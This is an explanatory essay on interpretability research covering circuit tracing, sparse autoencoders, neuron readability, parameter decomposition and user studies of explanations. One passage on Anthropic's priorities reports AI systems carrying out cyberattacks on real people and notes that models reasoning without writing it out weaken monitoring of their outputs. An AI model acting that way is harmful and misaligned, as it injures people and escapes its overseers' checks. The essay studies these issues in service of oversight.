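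To test this, the researchers reversed the activations of the features for the 6. The model answered 98, so the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed. They noticed that 9 + 9 ends in 8, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. If so, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which digit would change, but not what it would change to.

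### How often it works

The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy cases. Even so, a surrogate whose predictions differ half the time on moderately difficult text can't replace the model in general, so Ameisen and colleagues mainly study the local version.

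The local version always matches the original on the prompt it was built for, but people may not be able to understand it. Even after pruning, its graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring models' features, the successful investigations revealed mechanisms behind multi-step reasoning, planning and the suppression of made-up answers. Several other groups have since implemented the method.

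### A local surrogate built from the inside

The local replacement model is a local surrogate, like LIME's linear formula. The researchers compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

The two-unit network that computes |x1 − x2| shows what the error term hides. Suppose a poorly trained transcoder has only one feature, which imitates unit A and predicts an output of 0.9·ReLU(x1 − x2). At (0.8, 0.2), it predicts 0.54 and the network outputs 0.6. Adding an error term of 0.06 makes the match exact. Now keep that error term and try other inputs:

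| Input | Network | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The surrogate matches the network exactly at the chosen input and closely nearby, but it omits half of the mechanism, and nothing in the graph for (0.8, 0.2) shows the omission. In a graph of a real model, large error nodes are at least a warning, because they mark the parts of the computation that the features don't capture. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show where the errors came from.

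Freezing attention causes another gap in circuit tracing. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues studied how the 18-layer model completes the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the method doesn't explain. Golden's linear maps of language models also freeze attention, and they give the wrong slopes as a result.

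Circuit tracing has advantages over LIME. Its features come from activity inside the network and from training on a wide range of text, instead of from altered copies of one input. Researchers can also test the explanation by intervening on the network's internal activations, which LIME doesn't use. But the researchers acknowledge that the surrogate can match the original exactly on one prompt and still use a different mechanism. The results of their interventions generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

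### From many graphs to one model

Holistic understanding requires an account of how features interact on all prompts. The transcoder seems to offer one, since the weights between its features don't depend on the prompt. The virtual weight Vₛₜ measures how strongly feature s would influence feature t through the residual stream if both were active.

Interference makes virtual weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share the same list of numbers, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Those weights can be large without ever affecting an output. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

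They improved the list by taking into account which features occur together:

adjusted weight = Vₛₜ · E[aₛ·aₜ] / E[aₜ]

E stands for an average over many texts, and aₛ and aₜ are the two features' activations. If the features never occur together, the adjusted weight is zero. With this adjustment, many more of the top connections made sense, but some had tiny virtual weights and ranked highly mainly because their features often occurred together. The adjusted weights also handle inhibition poorly, because a feature that reliably blocks another will rarely be active at the same time as it.

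The global approach worked better for adding small numbers, where the researchers could study only the few features involved and plot each one's response to every pair of two-digit numbers. As with the curve circuit, the result was a general understanding of a narrow ability. A collection of such results would be valuable, but a holistic understanding would also require an account of how the abilities interact.

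Like other global summaries, the adjusted weights can also miss connections that matter only in rare or new situations.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network may have more than one successful trace. In the usual account of the two-unit network, units A and B each handle half of the inputs, and the output is A + B. We can also describe the same hidden layer with the quantities D = A − B and C = 2B. D is always x1 − x2, and C corrects the result when D is negative. The output is D + C, which equals A + B, so this account is also exactly right.

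At (0.2, 0.8), for example, A is 0 and B is 0.6, so D is −0.6 and C is 1.2. Both accounts give 0.6, and both pass an intervention test. Under the first, switching off B should give 0, and it does. Under the second, removing C while keeping D should give −0.6. This requires setting B to 0 and A to −0.6, and the network then outputs −0.6.

There are two good reasons to prefer the first account. First, A and B are the outputs of the two ReLUs, and A can't be −0.6 in normal use. Second, the first account needs only one active part for any input. But if superposition is common, a large model's features don't line up with its neurons, so only the second reason applies. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders build it in by penalising active features. Preferring fewer active features is sensible, but the preference comes from the researchers and may not reflect how the network is organised.

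Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit often had several possible interpretations. Larger networks could have fewer such ambiguities, but nobody can check all of their circuits.

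The ambiguity does little harm if the rival accounts always make the same predictions, as they do for the two-unit network. It is more serious if they agree only in the cases that researchers have tested. Someone who relied on the wrong account could then mispredict how the model responds to a new input, or change the wrong part when repairing the model.

### Google DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

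Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that in the first half of the year they tried to improve measures of how well the method could reconstruct a model's activations in an interpretable way. He doesn't think he learned much from this, and he became more interested in whether the method was useful for anything.

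In one test, the sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote. The team announced in March 2025 that it was making the autoencoders a lower priority.

The poor result on detecting harmful intent is moderately strong evidence that the features are not a complete list of the concepts the model uses. A nearly complete list should have been a good basis for detecting something so important. The features could still be meaningful, because a method that isn't aimed at a particular task can easily miss the distinction that the task needs.

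### Should researchers aim for full understanding?

A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal of creating a highly precise "MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thought recent breakthroughs had put the field on the right track.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't track every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. They also doubt that a model occupying terabytes could ever be described briefly enough for people to grasp. If a paragraph could capture the model, engineers could presumably have built a far simpler one. A shorter description would leave out unusual cases, where dangers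 often arise.

The argument about length is persuasive against a one-paragraph summary, but an explanation can take other forms. Nobody holds the whole design of an airliner in their head, yet engineers understand airliners well because they can look up any part and how it connects to the others. The important question is whether a network has parts that people can understand separately, and the curve circuit suggests that at least some networks do.

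Meteorologists also rely on mechanisms, but they describe them in terms of air pressure and temperature instead of molecules, so the weather comparison doesn't settle whether tracing mechanisms gives a holistic understanding. Researchers are trying to use features as a similar level of description for networks, although DeepMind's results suggest that they haven't found the right one yet.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, and describe its returns as "roughly nonexistent". Some of their examples are strong:

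- Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. With a different dataset, the pattern disappeared and another kind of sentence activated the neuron most.
- A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, that seemed to perform one task. A slight change in the task's format made those parts less able to account for the model's performance.
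- Saliency maps barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values.

The first two concern mechanisms directly, and both show an explanation failing outside the data it was derived from. The third is weaker evidence here because saliency maps are feature attributions and are not meant to describe circuits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. The method could help people alter a model predictably without knowing in detail how the model works. It is less suited to finding faults nobody has anticipated, because researchers choose in advance which patterns to look for.

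DeepMind's team made a similar shift. In December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering. They would instead try to solve specific problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and suit their skills, and measure progress by results. The Neuronpedia article, which Ameisen co-wrote, also expresses hope that the field will increasingly use its tools to gain practical insights about models.

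Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but has shifted its priorities substantially towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other systems have engaged in unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real people, and investigators need to know what drove it. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may become a less reliable way to detect unwanted behaviour.

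These reasons are about urgency and would apply even if the long-term programme were going well. Anthropic's decision is therefore weaker evidence against the possibility of full understanding than DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders is. But two leading teams have now decided that they can do more good by answering narrower questions, so a complete account of a frontier model is unlikely to come soon.

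### Are neurons readable after all?

Cammarata, who had sorted the curve images by hand, later joined those who believed that superposition made most neurons unreadable. He publicly changed his mind in October 2026. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its main evidence and that people can understand most neurons directly.

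One of Cammarata's arguments concerns the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car neuron seemed to spread its information across several dog neurons. In 2019, he and Chris Olah thought the network was storing "car" this way until later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example. The same researcher can therefore reach two incompatible explanations of the same circuit.

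He also trained new versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he added some architectural improvements developed since 2014, without changing the network's size or training data. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would predict. Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*.

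Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of its neurons have one main role, if strong positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

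He argues that many of the apparent exceptions arise because a neuron's role expands step by step. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Explanations like this are easy to construct after the fact, because people can usually find some connection between two things. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as one role and on whether weak activations matter. A better test is whether a description can predict when a neuron will be active. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, applied such tests and concluded that neurons are sparse, describable and predictable.

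*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reaches a similar conclusion by studying what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron was active for prompts about a password cracker and about the author of a Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron promoted the word "John" for both, because the software is called John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled.

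Other researchers were less impressed with Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* gives these reactions:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01%, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field.
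- Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

"A hunch" seems too dismissive now that the later papers have supplied experiments, though Potts was responding only to the essay. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because a person could have an accurate label for nearly every neuron and still be unable to say how millions of them together produce an argument or a computer program. In the two-unit network, the labels for A and B are most of the explanation because the output adds the two units. In a language model, much of the explanation lies in the connections, including the attention patterns that circuit tracing leaves out.

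Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so people can still interpret them, but no single neuron contains the fact. Anyone who wants to predict or alter the model's output about that fact has to know how the neurons combine.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire research but points out that mechanistic interpretability began partly as a way to anticipate problems before anyone had seen them, including outside a model's training data. A label that accurately describes a neuron on ordinary text might not hold in those situations, as with the neuron in BERT. Someone who knew only that the John neuron was active on prompts about password crackers would not have expected it to matter for a question about the Bible.

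## Can a network's parameters be split into parts that explain its behaviour?

Labels for neurons leave out how the neurons combine, which depends on the weights between them. Parameter decomposition starts from those weights. It writes a network's parameters as a sum of simple parts and tries to identify the few needed on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for an entire small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

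A transcoder replaces a layer with a wider one of a different design, which may compute things the original layer couldn't. Parameter decomposition keeps the original design, so any selection of the parts is a possible setting of the network's parameters, and changing a part changes the network itself.

### Splitting a weight matrix

The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), writes each weight matrix W as:

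W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each u and v is a list of numbers, and each product uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix. A part takes a weighted sum of the matrix's inputs, using v as the weights, then multiplies u by that sum and adds the result to the matrix's output. So v determines what the part responds to, and u determines what it contributes. Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting all the parts. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

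In the two-unit network that computes |x1 − x2|, the matrix of incoming weights has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The natural split has one part per unit. Part A passes x1 − x2 to unit A, and part B passes x2 − x1 to unit B. At (0.8, 0.2), part A alone produces the output of 0.6. Part B makes no difference there because it passes −0.6 to unit B, whose ReLU outputs 0.

Nobody can work out by hand which parts of a language model's parameters matter, so Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to estimate each part's causal importance, g, for every token of a text. A g of 1 means removing the part would change the model's output, and a g of 0 means it wouldn't.

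Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) write in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that the first version of parameter decomposition used more complex parts than the second, which introduced rank-one parts and tested them by removing others at random.

### Four requirements

Training adjusts the parts and the importance network together, with penalties that push them towards four requirements:

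1. The parts must sum to the network's parameters. Including Δ guarantees this, and a penalty on the squares of Δ's entries keeps it small.
2. Each input should need as few parts as possible. The penalty adds up gᵖ over all parts and tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a simple count of the parts with any importance.
3. The important parts must be enough to produce the output, whichever of the other parts remain.
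4. Each part should be simple. Being rank-one helps, and a further penalty discourages parts that matter too often.

To enforce the third requirement, training runs the model with each part at a reduced strength:

m = g + (1 − g)·r

Here r can be anything from 0 to 1. The part stays at full strength if g is 1 and has strength r if g is 0, so in the second case it can be removed completely, kept at full strength or set anywhere in between. The penalty is the divergence between the altered model's predicted probabilities and the original's, which is zero when they are identical.

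There are too many combinations of strengths to try them all, so training uses two kinds of sample. In one, each r is random. In the other, which gives the method its name, an optimiser adjusts the values of r to make the predictions as wrong as it can. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when training left out this second kind, the optimiser could find removals that left the model worse than random.

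The two-unit network shows why the fourth requirement needs its own penalty. Its incoming weight matrix is already rank-one, since the second row is the first multiplied by −1. A single part could therefore hold the whole matrix, and the network would need that part on every input. If the matrix is split into A and B, the network still needs one part per input, so the second requirement does not favour either option. The extra penalty favours the split. For each part it is s·log₂(1 + s), where s is the part's total importance over a batch of inputs. Over 1,000 inputs, the single part's penalty averages log₂(1,001), or 9.97, per input. A and B matter on 500 inputs each, so their combined penalty averages log₂(501), or 8.97, per input.

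### A decomposition that explains every input and nothing about the network

The third requirement is the strictest. It may seem excessive if an explanation already includes the parts behind an output, and those parts reproduce the output when everything else is removed.

Bushnaq and colleagues answer with a counterexample. For every input in the training data, they invent a part that gives the right output on that input, and they mark it as important only there. They then add a part that is never important, so that all the parts sum to the network's real parameters. This decomposition satisfies the first requirement exactly, needs only one part per input (the fewest possible), and reproduces every output perfectly.

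But it is a lookup table that someone could build from a list of inputs and outputs without looking inside the network, and it doesn't help with inputs that aren't on the list.

In the two-unit network, the invented part for (0.8, 0.2) could pass 0.75·x1 to unit A, which gives 0.6. The part for (0.5, 0.2) could pass 0.6·x1, which gives 0.3. Both outputs are correct, but neither part reflects how the network works. Turning both parts on together exposes the fault, because unit A then receives 1.35·x1 and the output is 1.08 at the first input and 0.675 at the second.

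Removing all the unimportant parts at once would never reveal that parts were invented, since each invented part works well alone. Requiring the output to stay the same under *any* combination of removals does reveal it, because some combinations leave the other invented parts in place. The same test catches pairs of parts that cancel each other out. If one part adds 5·x1 to unit A and another subtracts it, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as important.

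### When explanations add up

A decomposition that passes this test has a useful property. Let S₁ be the set of parts that explains input x₁, and S₂ the set that explains x₂. Then the union of the two sets should still work on both inputs:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

This follows from the third requirement. Any part in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁, so switching it on can't matter there.

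Part A explains (0.8, 0.2) and every other input where x1 is larger, and Part B explains the other half. With both parts on, the network is correct everywhere because the ReLU sets the irrelevant part's output to zero. LIME's tight linear formulas for the two halves, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, don't combine like this because their sum is zero for every input.

Bushnaq and colleagues imagine starting with explanations of single inputs, merging them into accounts of narrow abilities such as closing brackets, and continuing until they cover the entire model. This is the best reply so far to Kästner and Crook's premise that narrow explanations don't combine into an understanding of the whole.

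The union condition guarantees only that the merged parts still produce the right outputs. A person could merge thousands of parts correctly without seeing what they have in common. The condition also doesn't cover inputs that need parts found in neither explanation.

### The decomposition of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model that they had trained. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back. The method had 38,912 parts available and used about 10,000 of them. On average, the model needed 205 parts per token.

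The parts in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, and the 24 matrices contain 28 million. So the decomposition isn't a shorter description of the whole model, but a reader can ignore about 98% of that description for any one token.

The next table shows how well the parts predict text. Every row except the first leaves out Δ. "Training equivalent" is the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

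| What runs | Loss | Training equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

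The difference between a loss of 2.94 and 2.71 is substantial, because the original model had reached 2.94 after less than an eighth of its training. The supposedly important parts therefore reproduce a much weaker model. The other parts must also contribute something, since the model does better with them at random strengths than without them.

### Comparison with transcoders

When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD's parts damaged predictions less than transcoders with a similar number of active features, under three ways of counting. But VPD is trained on the model's final predictions, while transcoders are usually trained on the output of each layer. When the researchers trained the transcoders on final predictions too, VPD lost its lead. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

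However, those transcoders were sensitive to the choice of inputs. Some had trained on inputs from the original model, and they raised the loss by about 3 when they received inputs from other transcoders instead. VPD's results hardly depended on such choices. The researchers seem right to conclude that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating the layers.

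VPD also avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a general feature into many narrow ones. Transcoders given eight times as many features used nearly all of them. When the researchers varied VPD's capacity by the same factor, it kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 parts (counted slightly differently from above). The third requirement should have this effect, because narrow duplicates of a part would interfere with each other whenever several were on.

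### Attention and pronouns

Circuit tracing can't explain attention because it holds attention fixed. VPD splits the attention matrices in the same way as the network's other matrices. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head weights earlier tokens by comparing a "query" from the current token with "keys" from the earlier ones.

In the model's second layer, one query part and one key part were active on almost every token, and their interaction was strongest at short distances. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query parts had no noticeable effect. So a single pair of parts accounts for a behaviour spread over several heads, which someone studying one head at a time could easily miss.

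The researchers also looked for the parts behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest sufficient set of parts twice, once with adversarial removals and once without:

| Search | Parts found | Probability of "her" with only these parts | Probability after adversarial removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial removals | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
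| With adversarial removals | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six parts carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six parts also work for "The lady lost". But on their own they make the model more confident than it is with all its parts, because they leave out everything that favours other words. If some of what they leave out is turned back on, the six parts can't counteract it.

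For "The prince lost", the adversarial search found 160 parts, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess explanation. A smaller set of six parts was again enough to predict "his". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model also predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that much of the earlier research on circuits has the same weakness as the six-part explanation. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, but it is plausible that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour, even on similar inputs, while leaving out most of what the network does to produce it. The more faithful explanation is longer, and the researchers didn't try to understand all 150 of its parts.

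### Editing one part by hand

If a part's label is accurate, changing the part should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", but not on the same character elsewhere. They kept its v, so that it would respond to the same contexts, and replaced its u with a direction that favours the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

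They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby tokens, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both.

The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated parts. The example is decent evidence that they understood this part of the model, but not that editing by hand is the best way to change a model. They suggest that such edits might be most useful where good training examples are hard to get.

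### Stronger adversarial removal

The argument for adding up explanations depends on the third requirement, and the decomposition meets it only loosely. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved as they gave the optimiser more steps to find a harmful combination of removals:

| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
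| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So by 160 steps, removing supposedly unimportant parts has made the model's predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible removal. Suppose 100 idle parts each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The noise cancels out, but an optimiser that removes all the negative parts will shift the output by 0.5, even though each part contributes only 0.01. If the third requirement forbade every such shift, it would rule out decompositions that most people would accept.

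To limit this problem, the researchers made the optimiser use the same settings for all 128 texts in the test, so it couldn't tailor its removals to the noise in any one text. The collapse at 160 steps is therefore hard to dismiss as an artefact. The researchers suspect that much better robustness is possible.

The researchers admit that they don't know how much is enough. They suggest considering which removals people would want to make in practice. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology is very unlikely to accidentally pick the combination that an optimiser needed 320 steps to find. This standard is sensible for editing. For adding up explanations, the combinations that matter are the unions of parts from different inputs, and testing many of those directly would be more informative than testing random or worst-case removals. The researchers propose that future versions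 could focus the search on these combinations.

### What the parts leave unexplained

Nobody yet has a full account of how the parts interact. The links the researchers drew between parts show how strongly one influences another on a given prompt, but not the rule that connects them. In the two-unit network, knowing A and B isn't enough; we also need to know that the ReLU sets negative values to zero. In a language model, many parts can feed the same neuron, and its response depends on their total. A rough first measurement suggests that most pairs interact weakly, while a few parts interact with nearly all the others.

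Another gap is that nobody has explained the importance network. Based on the dimensions in the paper, it has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. People can often see from examples when a part matters, such as on the word "it" or on an opening bracket, but the exact rule for which 205 parts a new token needs is inside this network. ILLUME, the surrogate that chooses a different formula for each input, has a similar problem.

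The method also does not reliably find the same parts twice. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different random starting points and matched each part to its closest counterpart. The average similarity was 0.48 for the u lists and 0.52 for the v lists, where 1 means the same direction and untrained parts score about 0.13. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally good decompositions.

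Removal tests can't always show which decomposition to prefer. The two accounts of the two-unit network from the previous section, A + B and D + C, correspond to two ways of splitting its outgoing weights, and both splits pass every removal test. The only reason to prefer the first is that it has fewer active parts, and in a large network several decompositions might be almost equal by that measure.

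The most obvious limit is model size. A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and decomposing it took a long training run and careful tuning of several settings. Two papers from later in 2026 try to make more progress by setting less demanding goals.

### Decomposing only what matters for a task

Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts of a network that process chosen target inputs. Their method trains on two streams of text. A small number of rank-one parts must perform all the computation on the target inputs, while Δ stays fully on for ordinary text and performs the rest of the computation there.

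The second stream is essential. When the researchers trained on the target inputs alone, the parts reproduced the right outputs, but removing any of them had heavy side effects on other text. This is a milder version of the lookup table's fault, since the parts fitted the chosen inputs but did not match how the network handles other text.

One test targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 parts in the same four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues used, and it needed about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had required. A model made of only these parts had a divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. Some parts were surprisingly specific. For example, one responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it made the model worse at CSS but left its performance on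 other languages almost unchanged.

In a smaller test, Vigouroux and Sharkey examined whether explanations add up. They decomposed the model separately for two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and then for both together. Of the 77 parts in the joint decomposition, 69 closely matched a part from at least one of the separate ones. This is encouraging, though two such similar lines of code are about the easiest possible case.

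They then moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent tokens. The model normally completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". By removing parts, they could erase either completion with almost no effect on other text. Swapping the u lists of two pairs of parts made the model exchange the two completions. This swap is better evidence of understanding than the emoticon edit, because training had never optimised for swaps and the researchers tried only these two pairs, which they had picked in advance. They point out that short memorised phrases are an easy target, and that if a network has several redundant mechanisms for a task, some of them might be hidden in Δ.

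### Grounding the parts in activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, try to split the parameters of larger models by tying each part to a feature of the network's activations, similar to a sparse autoencoder's features. A part is on only when its feature is active. Training also compares the parts' total output with the output of the matrix itself, so the matrix's role need not be inferred from the model's final predictions many layers later.

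The new method was tested on only one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. An AI judge saw five texts, four that activated one part and one that activated a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judge was right 57% of the time with the new method and 22% with VPD, so VPD's parts were almost unreadable. A transcoder scored 60%, so the new method's advantage over older methods is less clear.

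The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD because Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity setting for all three models they tested, while Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this setting is sensitive and often needs tuning. But a version that adjusted the setting automatically did no better, which suggests that VPD does have trouble with larger models.

Cao and colleagues also chose features of Qwen's activations and deleted the parts that affected each one most. The effects were 6.7 times as concentrated on the chosen feature as when they deleted random parts, but that feature still accounted for only about 5% of the total change.

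They decomposed every attention and MLP matrix in only one model, GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019 and has 12 layers and 72 such matrices. In that model, they recovered much of a well-known circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Deleting one pair of parts greatly weakened the attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating "John".

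To make this work, they dropped the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Adding it to their transcoder version had made the results worse, and its effects on VPD were mixed. They still think the requirement could be valuable, partly because it prevents feature splitting, but leave the problem to future work. Without it, training does not ensure that the parts that explain one input stay harmless on another. The readable parts in Qwen-3-8B are therefore not evidence that explanations of single inputs could be combined in a model of that size.

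## What can people do with post-hoc explanations?

An AI judge could often pick out the text that didn't belong with a given part of Qwen-3-8B's parameters. This suggests that the parts have meanings, but not that anyone could use them. To find that out, researchers have to give people explanations and a task, such as one of the four that make up versatile understanding. They have run many such experiments on prediction, but recent work on finding faults often uses AI models instead of people.

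### Predicting outputs

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two ways to test whether people can predict a model's output. In forward simulation, they predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the input.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

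Some earlier studies asked people to predict the same outputs that the explanations were about. That is too easy, because a LIME explanation includes the surrogate's own prediction. In Hase and Bansal's study, students instead studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. The network was wrong on half of the test inputs, so students couldn't do well just by giving the right answer.

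The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the prediction) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
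| Prototype (a similar known example) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's on personal records and the prototype's on the counterfactual test were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, we should expect about one to pass the usual threshold by chance. But the margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the study could also have missed real improvements. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could explain some of the gains, though probably not much, since several methods produced no gain.

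LIME's success on personal records is plausible because they have a few features that people already understand. Its failure on film reviews is a bad sign for text, where people often use it.

These students received explanations of examples and had to work out the general pattern themselves. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied how well people think they do this. The participants, who had little technical knowledge of AI, saw 16 loan applications at a time, with colours and SHAP scores showing how each feature affected the predicted risk of default. They could load more applications or invent their own. The model was a random forest with only seven features, so it should have been easier to learn than most neural networks.

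Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 took part online. They repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

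The test had eight questions, most of which asked for the predicted risk of a new applicant. People with a moderator got 2.85 right on average and those online got 2.66. Guessing would have given 1.86, so both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought.

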